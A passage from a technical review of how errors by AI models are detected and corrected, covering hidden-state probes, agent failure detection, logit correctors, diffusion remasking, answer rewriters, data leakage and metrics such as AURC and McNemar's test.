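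The gains on the two tasks were more alike as a share of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. Hidden states closed about 14% of that gap on recall for both models, and 16% to 17% on multiple choice. They seem to add information on both tasks, but the practical benefit is small when the baseline is already strong.

With few labels, a simple reading of the hidden states can predict errors less well than the model's output. In *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) used 50 labelled questions to find the difference between the average hidden states for correct and incorrect answers, then used this difference as a direction for judging new answers. Across 12 models and three knowledge benchmarks, this method did worse than the best output-based method in all 36 cases, by 3.4 to 26.0 points. A signal weaker than the output can still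 add information to it, so this result is compatible with the gains that Li and colleagues found.

TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, was an exception. The hidden states did better than the output for 11 of the 12 models, by up to 41.3 points, but the advantage vanished for Qwen2.5-14B. Most of the advantage appears to come from the wording of the answers, because a direction computed from the answers without the questions kept 96% of the accuracy. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the outputs of larger models also reflect this signal.

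Some errors may leave no usable trace in the hidden states. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) found that when a model gives a false answer because it recalls incorrect knowledge, its hidden states largely overlap with those of correct answers. Standard detectors failed on these errors. The hidden states for another type of false answer formed distinct clusters, which made those errors easy to detect.

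### Does a model's own state reveal more than another model's?

If a model's hidden states contain private information about its chance of success, a probe on them should predict its errors better than a probe on a different model's hidden states. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Ein-Dor et al., 2026) tested this on three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers trained probes on each model's hidden states, taken after it read a question but before it answered. Some probes predicted that model's own success, and others predicted the success of one of the other two.

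On ordinary test sets, a model's own hidden states had no advantage in mathematics, and on factual questions they had none for two of the three models. One reason is that models tend to fail on the same questions. Two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones, so a signal that predicts one model's success also largely predicts the other's.

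Ashuach and colleagues then tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these questions, a model's own states gave a consistent advantage of about 5% for factual questions, but still none for mathematics. The factual advantage grew in the later layers, which fits the idea that each model retrieves facts from its own memory as it processes the question.

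The test shows that private information exists, but it exaggerates how useful that information is. On these questions, anything the other model's states reveal about its own success is misleading about the primary model's success, which widens the gap. In practice, nobody knows in advance which questions these will be. If the primary model is closed, its users may lose little by training a probe on an open model of similar ability.

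Xiao and colleagues also tested two larger models, Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, and found no sign that either had an advantage in predicting its own correctness. When shown the answers, Qwen predicted the correctness of both models better than Llama did, probably because Qwen could answer more of the questions correctly. When shown only the questions, Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's success with 78.2% accuracy. These last figures are weak evidence, because Llama answers 78.3% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would have done just as well.

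### One predictor for many models

If a model has little private knowledge of its errors, the record of other models' mistakes can help to predict them. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the graded answers of eight models and compared it with copies trained on just one model each. The table gives their AUROCs on MMLU:

| Primary model | Predictor trained on that model | Predictor trained on eight models |
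|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.857 | 0.890 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.811 | 0.865 |
| Phi-3-mini (not among the eight) | 0.853 | 0.876 |
| Qwen3-32B (not among the eight) | 0.876 | 0.877 |

The shared predictor worked at least as well even for the two models whose answers were not in its training data. A developer could therefore start with such a predictor before collecting any errors from a new primary model. On a new dataset, its ranking remained reliable, but its probabilities needed recalibration.

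Part of the shared predictor's improvement may come from having more examples, since it learned from eight sets of about 10,000 graded answers, while each single-model predictor learned from one. In practice, anyone can get this extra data by having several models answer the same questions.

The improvement let Llama3-70B abstain less often. With errors limited to 5% of the answers it gave, its coverage (the share of questions answered) was 30.0% higher with the shared predictor than with its own confidence, and 10.8% higher than with a predictor trained on a single model.

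### Detection without labelled failures

Developers may have few labelled errors or none. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) examined this problem for agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks. Their agents served simulated airline and retail customers. Only 64 of 660 runs succeeded, and many of the failed runs ended with a polite reply and no error message.

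Their detector learns what a successful run looks like. From the successful runs, it computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each activation at the moment before the agent acts. For a new step with activations h, the score is

z = ‖(h − μ)/σ‖ / √d,

where d is the number of activations. If every activation is one standard deviation from its mean, z is 1. The score of a run is the highest z among its steps.

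This distance had an AUROC of 0.787. Counting the steps in a run, which requires no access to the model, reached 0.716, and comparing the run's text with that of successful runs reached 0.551. A language model asked to judge the runs did no better than chance.

Labelled failures added almost nothing in Naagarajan and Streif's experiments. They combined the activation distance with the text comparison and a check for tool errors. This combination had an AUROC of 0.859 with equal weights and 0.862 with weights chosen using labelled failures. A probe trained on labelled successes and failures did worse than the simple activation distance. The equal-weight AUROC fell to 0.813, the more realistic figure, when they excluded each successful run from the reference it was compared with.

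The method still needs some labels, because someone has to identify the successful runs. It also suits this task unusually well, because in most of the failures the agent gave up, which makes its activations differ from those of a successful run. Among failures without any tool error, the distance had an AUROC of only 0.624. On arithmetic problems, where a failure was a confident wrong answer, its AUROC was 0.733 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.63 for Mistral-Small-24B. Comparing the text worked slightly better for Mistral-Small-24B.

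## How are errors in generated text corrected?

A corrector can fix a forecast by adding a number to it, and a classifier's output by picking another label from a fixed list. Neither method works for text. One paragraph can't be subtracted from another, so text has no residual in the ordinary sense. A text can also be correct in many different wordings. If a model writes "The meeting is on Tuesday" and the reference answer is "They meet on Tuesday", several words differ but nothing needs correcting.

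Errors also build up as the text grows. Most language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the text before it, so a wrong step early in a calculation can make later steps wrong. Even if mistakes were independent, a model that got each token right 99% of the time would write 100 tokens without a mistake only 37% of the time.

Some text correctors learn to adjust the scores of possible next tokens, some learn to label each generated token as right or wrong, and others learn from pairs of a faulty draft and a better one, all without using a residual.

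### Adjusting the scores of the next token

Before writing a token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Because the scores are numbers, a second model can add a correction to them. Kishore (2026), in *Safe Error Correction for Language Models*, built a module called CRN v2 that does this for Gemma 4 E2B, a small language model from Google. The corrected scores are

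ℓ̂ = ℓ + g · U GELU(D h).

Here ℓ is the list of original scores, and h is the model's final hidden state, a list of 1,536 numbers. The matrix D condenses h to 128 numbers. The function GELU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and moves large negative ones to nearly zero. The matrix U then produces 262,144 adjustments, one for each token in the vocabulary. The factor g starts near zero, so at first the module barely changes the scores. Training changes only the module's 34 million weights, 0.7% as many as Gemma's text model has.

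Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Australia and only two tokens are possible, "Sydney" with a score of 2 and "Canberra" with a score of 1. The model gives Sydney a probability of 73% and Canberra 27%. If the module adds 2 to Canberra's score, Canberra's probability rises to 73% and Sydney's falls to 27%.

Kishore trained the module on 83,400 pairs of a right answer and a wrong one from Gemma. The first stage raised the probability of the right answers, and the second taught the module to prefer them to the wrong ones. During the first stage, a penalty discouraged it from straying from the primary model:

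loss = task loss + λ Σ p ln(p / p̂).

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original probabilities p and the corrected ones p̂. It is zero when they are equal and grows as they differ more. In the Canberra example, the swap lowers the task loss, −ln p̂(Canberra), from 1.31 to 0.31. With Kishore's λ of 0.1, the penalty rises from 0 to only 0.046, so the correction lowers the total loss. A change that doesn't make the right answer more likely only adds a penalty. But the penalty applies only to answers in the correction data, so training doesn't directly keep answers to unrelated questions the same.

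Kishore tested the module on a 60-question exam and three other sets of questions. For comparison, he also fine-tuned Gemma with LoRA, a common method that trains small additions to the weights inside the model. The table shows the number of right answers:

| Test | Questions | Gemma alone | With CRN v2 | With LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction exam | 60 | 7 | 32 | 50 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 200 | 125 | 125 | 64 |
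| BoolQ (reading comprehension) | 200 | 144 | 144 | 110 |
| Car-wash questions | 8 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

LoRA corrected far more of the exam but lost between 17 and 75 percentage points on the other tests, where CRN v2 lost nothing.

The exam is weak evidence of performance on new questions, because all 60 of its questions appear word for word in the training data. A program that looked up the stored answers would have scored 60. Kishore also tried 120 reworded questions, but the rewording mostly added phrases such as "Can you answer:". CRN v2 got 43% of these right and LoRA 78%. The paper describes the 32 right answers on the exam as 53% of Gemma's errors corrected, but Gemma had 7 right to begin with. That makes a net gain of 25 on 53 errors, or 47%, and the totals don't show whether the module changed any of the original 7 to wrong answers.

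The comparison with LoRA is also uneven. Kishore argues that CRN v2 preserves Gemma's abilities because Gemma's weights are frozen, but LoRA freezes them too. The LoRA version had a fifth as many trainable weights and trained for longer. Kishore mentions the KL penalty only for CRN v2, and if LoRA was trained without it, that could explain some of LoRA's losses. In another experiment, he added the correction to the hidden states at layer 7 of 35 instead of to the final scores. After the second training stage, this version answered only 13% of a small MMLU sample correctly, so freezing the primary model is not enough to preserve its abilities.

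### Regenerating suspect tokens

CRN v2 can't change a token the model has already written. Changing written tokens is easier in diffusion language models, which start with every position masked, or blank, and fill in one or more positions at each step. Filling in several at once is fast, but it causes errors because the model picks each token without taking the others into account. For a city's name, it might pick "New" for one position and "Angeles" for the next.

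Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *BackPlay*, added an error detector to a finished diffusion model. It is a small network that reads the model's hidden states, as the probes that only detect errors do, and estimates whether each visible token is right. They created its training examples in four steps:

1. Mask some of the tokens in a correct text.
2. Mask more of them, and have the frozen model guess the newly masked tokens from what remains.
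3. Put the model's most confident guesses into the fuller text from the first step.
4. Train the detector to recognize which visible tokens differ from the original.

The model makes these guesses with little context, so mistakes that looked plausible at first can become clear when there is more text. A token counts as right only if it is identical to the original, so the detector also learns to treat some harmless synonyms as errors.

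During generation, the system periodically masks the tokens it estimates are most likely to be wrong, and the model fills them in again when more of the text is in place. In a test with a one-billion-parameter model, the system did this every four steps, masking at most two tokens whose estimated chance of being wrong was above 75%. The system temporarily exempts tokens it has just masked from being masked again, because otherwise it could keep removing a token that the model keeps restoring.

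Liu and colleagues tested BackPlay on LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, using GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths problems. The table gives the accuracy, followed in brackets by the average number of passes through the model per answer. In the last column, the system masked tokens at random instead of using the detector:

| Tokens per step | No correction | BackPlay | Random masking |
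|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.4% (160) | 76.7% (246) | 75.8% (338) |
| 2 | 70.3% (78) | 74.3% (109) | 72.0% (156) |
| 3 | 61.3% (52) | 70.8% (66) | 66.6% (75) |
| 4 | 56.2% (40) | 67.5% (50) | 63.1% (59) |
| 5 | 47.7% (37) | 59.5% (40) | 51.1% (41) |

BackPlay helps most when the model generates more tokens per step. At four tokens per step, it raised accuracy by 11 points with about 25% more passes, while at one token per step it raised accuracy by 1 point with 50% more. Even counting the extra passes, BackPlay at three tokens per step was slightly more accurate than the uncorrected model at two, with 16% fewer passes. On MBPP, a set of programming tasks, BackPlay at two tokens per step matched the uncorrected model at one, with 42% fewer passes.

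Random masking achieved between 29% and 61% of BackPlay's gain on GSM8K, so part of the benefit comes from giving the model another try with more context. The rest of the gain came from the detector, which also required fewer passes.

The source of the training errors mattered even more. When Liu and colleagues trained the detector on random tokens instead of the model's own wrong guesses, accuracy at three tokens per step was 63.6%, versus 70.8% for BackPlay. The number of passes hardly rose above the uncorrected model's, which suggests that this detector rarely flagged anything. A model's own mistakes usually fit the surrounding words, so they look less out of place than random tokens.

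### Rewriting the draft

A separate model can also read a finished draft and write a new version. Welleck, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Sequences by Learning to Self-Correct*, trained a rewriter of this kind for maths problems whose answers are short programs. The primary model writes several programs for each problem, and running them shows which ones give the right result. The researchers pair wrong programs with right ones for the same problem, and the rewriter learns to turn the first into the second. They pick pairs with a probability proportional to

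exp(α × improvement + β × similarity).

The second term favours right answers that resemble the draft. The rewriter then produces its own corrections, which join the collection of programs, and the process repeats.

Pairing works even when there are many right answers, because the rewriter only has to learn how to turn a draft into one of them. One problem was to find how many hours a woman spends grooming two dogs in 30 days, at 20 minutes per dog per day. The draft gave the product of the three numbers, 1,200, which is the time in minutes. The rewriter added a line that divides by 60.

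Removing parts of the method lowered accuracy on a mixture of arithmetic problems from the 78% achieved with the full method. Accuracy fell to 62% when the second program in a pair no longer had to be better than the first, and to 73% without the rewriter's own corrections. Choosing pairs at random instead of by the formula lowered it only to 77%.

On GSM8K, the primary model got 8.6% of the problems right, and rewriting every draft raised this to 21.3%. Rewriting only the wrong drafts, which requires knowing the answers, gave 24.2%. The difference of 3 points is due to the rewriter making right answers wrong, which it did to about a third of them. Rewriting everything still raised accuracy because so few drafts were right to begin with.

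The same 1.3-billion-parameter rewriter raised the accuracy of a version of GPT-3, which has an estimated 175 billion parameters, from 36.8% to 45.0%, although it had never trained on that model's drafts. But in this test it rewrote only the wrong drafts. If it had rewritten all of them and made 22% of the right answers wrong, there would have been no gain.

In *Aligner*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied rewriting to conversation, where an answer can be more or less helpful or harmful instead of simply right or wrong. They collected about 50,000 examples, each with a question, a model's answer and an improved answer written by GPT-4, another language model or a person. If the original answer was already good, they kept it as the target. They first trained the rewriter to copy answers unchanged, which improved its final performance.

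A single trained Aligner, which rewrites other models' answers, raised most scores for 11 models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The version with 7 billion parameters raised GPT-4's harmlessness by 26% and 28% on two datasets, but lowered its reliability on TruthfulQA by 1.2%. It also lowered Llama2-70B-Chat's helpfulness by 6.6% on one dataset. The paper's headline figure, an average helpfulness gain of 68.9%, comes from two dialogue datasets. The average helpfulness gain was 21.9% on the two datasets that also measured harmlessness. Prompting GPT-4 to criticise and revise its own answers improved helpfulness more than Aligner did (27% compared with 17%), but improved harmlessness less (15% compared with 27%).

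More recent work uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for revisions that turn out right. *ThinkTwice* (Jiao, Wen et al., 2026) trains one model in alternating steps to solve a maths problem and to revise its own solution. With Qwen3-4B, the average score on five benchmarks was 65.6% before revision and 71.9% after. The same model without this training improved from 56.0% to 64.1% by revising, so the ability to revise was largely present before training. The trained model was also the best at revising drafts from the other models in the comparison. These scores count a problem as solved if at least one of four answers is right, so they may not show when revision makes a right answer wrong, as long as another answer is still right.

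In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a critic trained with reinforcement learning comments on a program, and the primary model revises it. On difficult programming problems, this raised the success rate from 7.9% to 11.8%. Revision broke correct programs at a rate of 0.85%, compared with 3.03% for a critic trained only on examples. With three rounds of criticism, the success rate reached 15.2% and the rate of breakage stayed the same.

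### Answers fixed and answers broken

Revising generated text follows the break-even rule for overruling a classifier. If a revision fixes a share R of the wrong answers and breaks a share H of the right ones, it raises accuracy only when the initial accuracy is below R/(R + H). A corrector with fixed R and H therefore lowers accuracy once the primary model's accuracy exceeds that threshold.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, measured these rates for 29 models that reconsidered their own answers, without special training or new information. Always accepting the revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task. Two other systems are more cautious. *REIN* (2026) describes a model that reflects on its draft and can abstain, and *CounterRefine* (2026) describes a system that looks up evidence before it revises a factual answer. The table compares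 them with three of Zhang's cases and with the rewriter from 2022:

| System | Right at first | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained rewriter from 2022, GSM8K | 9% | 17% | 35% |
| REIN | 77% | 82 of 747 (11%) | 22 of 2,454 (0.9%) |
| CounterRefine with Claude, factual questions | 64% | 180 (12%) | 8 (0.3%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B alone, GSM8K | 17% | 381 of 1,089 (35%) | 44 of 230 (19%) |
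| Llama-3.1-70B alone, BoolQ | 89% | 122 of 349 (35%) | 159 of 2,921 (5%) |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus alone, GSM8K | 92% | 27 of 99 (27%) | 31 of 1,220 (3%) |

Both Llama models fixed 35% of their wrong answers, and the larger one changed a much smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones. The larger model still lost accuracy because it started at 89%, and at its rates a second pass lowers any accuracy above 87%. The smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, gained a lot, but it started at 17% on GSM8K, far below its normal score. The second pass may therefore have repaired badly prompted first answers more than faulty reasoning.

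REIN and CounterRefine made fewer than 1% of right answers wrong, but they corrected only about one in nine wrong answers. CounterRefine changed just 5.6% of all answers, and it had new evidence to base the changes on.

Zhang also trained a gate that decides from the first answer whether to request a revision. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, always revising lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while using the gate raised it to 86.0%. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on questions about causes, always revising raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but using the gate eliminated the whole gain. Zhang calls the gate results exploratory because the saved records aren't enough to confirm that, for every gate, the test questions were separate from those used to build it.

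Kishore reports only accuracy before and after correction, as do Liu and colleagues, so it is unknown how many right answers CRN v2 and BackPlay make wrong. *Speculative Correction* (2026) gives counts for another system in which a diffusion model refines a draft. Among 2,000 GSM8K answers, the system was right 217 times where the ordinary model was wrong, and wrong 101 times where the ordinary model was right. Some of these differences may be chance variation between runs, but a system that makes one right answer wrong for every two it corrects needs a primary model that makes many mistakes to be useful.

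### Access, cost and reuse

The three designs suit different situations, mainly because they need different access to the primary model:

| | CRN v2 | BackPlay | Aligner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Hidden states and token scores | Hidden states and control over generation | The question and the finished answer |
| Extra work per answer | A small calculation for each token | 8% to 70% more passes on maths problems | A second model writes a whole answer |
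| Use with another primary model | Needs new training | Needs new training | Worked with 11 models after one training |

CRN v2 should need the least computation, although Kishore's version took about a second per token on an Apple M4 computer. His program reprocesses the whole text for every new token. The formula needs only the latest hidden state, so storing earlier calculations, as language models normally do, should avoid most of this delay.

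A rewriter works with models that users can reach only through a company's service, but it has to wait for the complete draft. *Leveraging Importance Sampling to Detach Alignment Modules from Large Language Models* (2025) criticises Aligner for this delay before the first word appears. *Stream Aligner* (2025) shortens the wait by correcting one sentence at a time. The primary model continues from the corrected sentence, so an early mistake is less likely to affect the rest.

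*FactCorrector* (2026) compares a trained rewriter, which needs only one language model call per answer, with a more elaborate procedure that needs several. The rewriter did well on questions like those in its training data. Its gains were smaller on two other datasets, though most of its scores there were at least as good as those of the original answers.

A second model can also give advice and leave the writing to the primary model. In *How to Train Your Advisor* (2025), a small adviser trained with GPT-4.1 mini raised GPT-5.2's accuracy on tax problems from 67.2% to 85.6%, without any training on GPT-5.2's answers. Plain-text advice transfers between models more easily than a correction to hidden states, and developers can train the adviser with a cheap model before using it with an expensive one.

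## How can one tell whether a corrector works?

The most common mistake in building a corrector is training it on the errors the primary model makes on the primary model's own training data. A flexible model can nearly memorise that data, so it makes few errors there, and those are often unlike the errors it makes on new inputs.

Suppose an image classifier gets 1% of its training images wrong but 15% of new ones, and one image in five is blurred:

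| | Training images | Wrong | New images | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred | 2,000 | 20 (1%) | 2,000 | 800 (40%) |
| Sharp | 8,000 | 80 (1%) | 8,000 | 700 (9%) |
| All | 10,000 | 100 (1%) | 10,000 | 1,500 (15%) |

An error detector fitted to the classifier's training images learns that about 1% of the classifier's answers are wrong and that blur makes no difference. On new images, errors are 15 times as common, and the classifier is more than four times as likely to get a blurred image wrong as a sharp one. Recalibrating the detector could correct its estimate of the overall error rate, but it couldn't make the detector account for blur.

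For a linear regression fitted by least squares, an exact formula shows which training residuals are too small. Let rᵢ be the residual of example i in training, and r₍₋ᵢ₎ its residual after refitting the model without that example. Then

rᵢ = (1 − hᵢ) r₍₋ᵢ₎.

The leverage hᵢ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how strongly an example pulls the fitted line towards itself, and it is highest for unusual inputs. If a model fitted without an ordinary delivery misses that delivery's time by 10 minutes, and the delivery's leverage is 0.05, its residual when included in training is 9.5 minutes. For an unusually long trip with the same miss and a leverage of 0.8, the training residual is only 2 minutes. A corrector trained on these residuals would learn that forecasts are most accurate for unusual trips, although in use they are usually least accurate there.

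RIO and the skin-lesion detector both learned from the primary model's outputs on that model's training data. How much this matters depends on the gap between the primary model's error on its training data and its error on new data. Developers can measure this gap before they build a corrector.

### Splitting the data

The remedy is to use out-of-fold residuals and to keep separate data for each later decision:

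1. Set aside a validation set and a test set.
2. Divide the remaining examples into, say, five equal parts, or folds. Train the primary model five times, each time on four folds, and record its predictions for the fifth. Every example now has a prediction from a model that did not train on it.
3. Fit the corrector to the errors in these predictions.
4. Train the final primary model on all five folds. Run it with the corrector on the validation set, and use the results to choose the threshold for flagging an output or the fraction of each correction to apply.
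5. Run the finished system once on the test set.

The validation set can't also serve as the test set, because picking the version with the best result favors versions that got lucky. If a developer compares 20 versions of a corrector that all have no effect, and each measured gain has an independent random error of about one percentage point, the best version will appear to gain 1.9 points on average.

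The five temporary models each train on only 80% of the data, so they usually make slightly more errors than the final one. Their confidence scores may also be on different scales. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) warns that pooling the predictions from all folds can give quite a different score from scoring each fold separately and averaging the results.

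If nobody can retrain the primary model, the corrector needs labelled examples from outside that model's training data, such as those in a log of its use. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) split a classifier's test patients at random, fitted error detectors on 3,080 of them, and tested the detectors on the other 3,081 and on patients from other hospitals.

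### Leakage

Leakage occurs when information about the test cases reaches the corrector during training, as with the exam questions in CRN v2's training data. A random split doesn't prevent the less obvious leakage that occurs when examples are related. For example, orders placed during the same storm share the same delays, so a delivery platform should keep each evening's orders together and test on later evenings than it trained on.

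Li and colleagues took several precautions when they tested whether hidden states help detect errors. In their recall task, a language model answered each prompt six times, and they kept all six answers in the same fold. They derived vocabularies and scales only from the training folds.

A detector could still memorise which catalogue numbers were real, because the same numbers occurred under different prompts. One experiment turned each number into a statement that it exists in the catalogue. The resulting 10,168 statements contained only 870 distinct texts, and about 93% to 94% of the test statements also appeared word for word in the training data.

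Li and colleagues tried to divide the data so that no number appeared on both sides, but shared prompts and numbers linked 99% of the records into a single group. They then divided the catalogue numbers into five blocks and judged each answer only by its numbers in the block under test. The detector without hidden states had an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.99 in the main test, and adding hidden states raised it by 0.029 instead of 0.002. This test changes the task as well as the split, so the difference doesn't measure memorisation alone. Still, it shows that we can't assume the main result holds for unfamiliar numbers.

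### Scoring an error detector

A risk–coverage curve shows how many errors remain as a system answers more of its inputs. To draw one, a developer sorts the outputs from most to least trusted and accepts them in that order. The selective risk is the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. Suppose a detector ranks ten answers, and the fourth and ninth are wrong:

| Answers accepted | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
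|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| As a share of accepted answers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| As a share of all ten answers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The area under the risk–coverage curve, or AURC, is the average selective risk. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) writes it as

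AURC = (1/N) Σ Rₖ,

where Rₖ is the selective risk after accepting k of the N answers. Here it is the average of the third row, 0.131. Lower is better. A random order would give 0.2 on average because, as *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) points out, its expected risk equals the overall error rate at every coverage.

The best possible order puts both errors last, which gives an AURC of (1/9 + 2/10)/10 = 0.031. Subtracting this from the detector's AURC leaves an excess AURC (e-AURC) of 0.100. If answers have the same score, *ShiftGuard* (2026) uses the expected risk when they are ordered randomly, so the result doesn't depend on how the file is sorted.

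*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) proposes an alternative, the area under the generalized risk–coverage curve (AUGRC). It is the average of the last row, 0.09. AURC divides the errors by the number of accepted answers, so an error near the top of the ranking has a very large effect. Among ten answers, an error in first place adds 0.293 to AURC, 29 times as much as an error in last place. The same error adds 0.10 to AUGRC, ten times as much as an error in last place.

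This weighting can make a worse system look better, as three other rankings of ten answers show:

| Places of the wrong answers | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 10 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.303 | 0.11 |
| 5 and 6 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.149 | 0.11 |
| 4, 5 and 6 | 70% | 0.43 | 0.259 | 0.18 |

The system with three errors has a better AURC than the one with errors in places 1 and 10, although it is less accurate and ranks its errors worse. Traub and colleagues found a real case on CIFAR-10, where one method had higher accuracy and a better ranking than another but a worse AURC because of a few confident errors. Many of the images with such errors were ambiguous or mislabeled, so AURC can magnify the effect of bad labels.

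With many examples, AUGRC depends only on AUROC and the accuracy a:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)².

AUGRC is the chance that a random output is wrong and more trusted than a second random output. (Computing it as a direct sum over N examples gives a value higher by (1 − a)/2N, which is 0.01 in the first example.) If the primary model stays the same, its accuracy a is constant and AUGRC ranks detectors in the same order as AUROC. AURC is still informative for a system that will accept only its most trusted outputs, because only confident errors matter there.

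An average over all coverages cannot replace the risk at the coverage a system will use. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) notes that a method can have a good area under the risk-coverage curve because it does best at coverages of 50% to 70%, yet do worse than its rival at 80%. If a hospital's doctors can review one case in five, the model handles the other 80%, so the hospital needs to know the risk at that coverage.

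### When the primary models differ

Some detectors require changes to the primary model, such as a different way of training it. Each detector then faces a different set of errors, and a less accurate primary model can make its detector look better. The table compares two systems that rank ten answers each. The second is identical to the first except that its two least trusted answers are also wrong:

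| Places of the wrong answers | Accuracy | AUROC | Excess AURC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 90% | 0.56 | 0.055 | 0.065 | 0.05 |
| 6, 9 and 10 | 70% | 0.90 | 0.031 | 0.096 | 0.08 |

The second system is clearly worse, but its AUROC and excess AURC are better because its additional errors are easy to detect. AURC and AUGRC rank the two systems correctly. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) therefore recommends a measure that includes the primary model's accuracy, and it uses AURC.

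A more accurate primary model can also change the AUROC. *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts* (Nguyen, Li and Peng, 2025) detects errors by checking whether the image-and-text model CLIP recognizes the features of the class it chose, such as a camel's hump. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, this method had an AUROC of 80.6%, compared with 78.9% for softmax confidence. But the method also changes CLIP's answers, which raised accuracy from 56.7% to 62.3%. For another version of CLIP with an accuracy of 61.9%, softmax confidence had an AUROC of 80.1%, which reduces the method's advantage from 1.7 points to 0.5. With a different image network, the two versions were equally accurate and the advantage was 0.1 points.

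AURC has the opposite weakness, since it can improve when the primary model makes fewer errors, even if the detector is no better at finding them. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) reports that AURC fell by 36% on one dataset, while AUROC rose only from 89.3% to 91.5%. The method retrains the classifier and also raised its accuracy, so the fall in AURC is a real benefit but isn't all due to better detection. Researchers who compare detectors on different primary models should report the models' accuracy separately.

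### Scoring a correction

For a system that changes answers, the basic result is the number of wrong answers it fixed minus the number of right answers it broke. Suppose two correctors each process the same 1,000 answers, of which 800 were right at first:

| | Fixed | Broken | Accuracy after | Chance of so uneven a split by luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrector A | 12 | 0 | 81.2% | 0.05% |
| Corrector B | 30 | 18 | 81.2% | 11% |

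The last column comes from McNemar's test, which looks only at the answers that changed between right and wrong. If a corrector is no better than the primary model, each of these is as likely to be a break as a fix, like a coin toss. Twelve tosses in a row come out the same way about once in 2,000 tries, but a split of 30 to 18 or worse is common. For larger counts, a developer can calculate

z = (fixed − broken) / √(fixed + broken).

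A z above 2 is unlikely to be luck. *Speculative Correction* reports 217 fixed and 101 broken answers, which gives a z of 6.5, so chance is a poor explanation for the overall gain.

Treating 80.0% and 81.2% as results from two separate sets of questions would hide the difference between A and B. The standard error would be about 1.8 points, so neither gain would look meaningful. For numerical predictions, the paired comparison calculates how much the correction reduced the squared error in each case, then divides the average reduction by its standard error.

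These tests assume the cases are independent. If a model gives six identical answers to each prompt, treating them as six separate cases makes the standard error too small by a factor of √6, or about 2.4. Li and colleagues avoided this with a grouped bootstrap. They drew prompts at random, kept all answers to each, and recalculated the difference between two detectors. The spread over 20,000 draws gave the uncertainty.

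Counting fixes and breaks also treats all errors as equally serious. If some matter more, as missed cancers did in the skin-lesion tests, developers should report each kind of error separately and multiply its count by a weight that reflects how serious it is. They should choose the weights before they see the results.

A corrector can also raise overall accuracy while lowering it for one group. For example, a corrector might be tested on 900 scans from a city hospital, where it fixes 40 answers and breaks 10, and 100 from a rural clinic, where it fixes 1 and breaks 9. Overall it gains 22 correct answers, but accuracy at the clinic falls by eight percentage points. If fixes and breaks were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 9 to 1 would occur only 2% of the time.

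But if the developer had checked 20 groups, luck would produce one result below 5% on average. The Holm correction, which Traub and colleagues use when they compare many detectors, allows for this. With 20 groups, the smallest probability passes only if it is below 5%/20 = 0.25%, the next only if it is below 5%/19, and so on. The clinic's result would not pass, so the developer would need more scans from the clinic before drawing a conclusion.

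### Baselines

A corrector needs to outperform simpler methods as well as the uncorrected model. For an error detector, the first comparison is with softmax confidence, which needs no second model. Researchers can weaken this baseline by accident. Jaeger and colleagues found that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds many high probabilities to exactly 1, which erases the ranking among them. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, this happened to 82% of the scores, and the AUROC was 0.86, compared with 0.95 in 64-bit arithmetic. A new detector could therefore appear to match or beat softmax confidence when it is actually worse.

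Leaving information out of the baseline has a similar effect. When Li and colleagues removed word probabilities and agreement among repeated answers from their multiple-choice detector for Qwen2.5-7B, the gain from adding hidden states rose from 0.029 to 0.257. The complete detector's score fell from 0.849 to 0.825, but the baseline's fell much further, to 0.568.

For numerical predictions, the simplest baseline is a constant offset. Suppose forecasts are five minutes too low on average and have a mean squared error of 61. Adding five minutes to every forecast lowers the error by 5² = 25, to 36. A corrector that reduces the error to 34 has cut it by 44%, but the constant offset alone cuts it by 41%.

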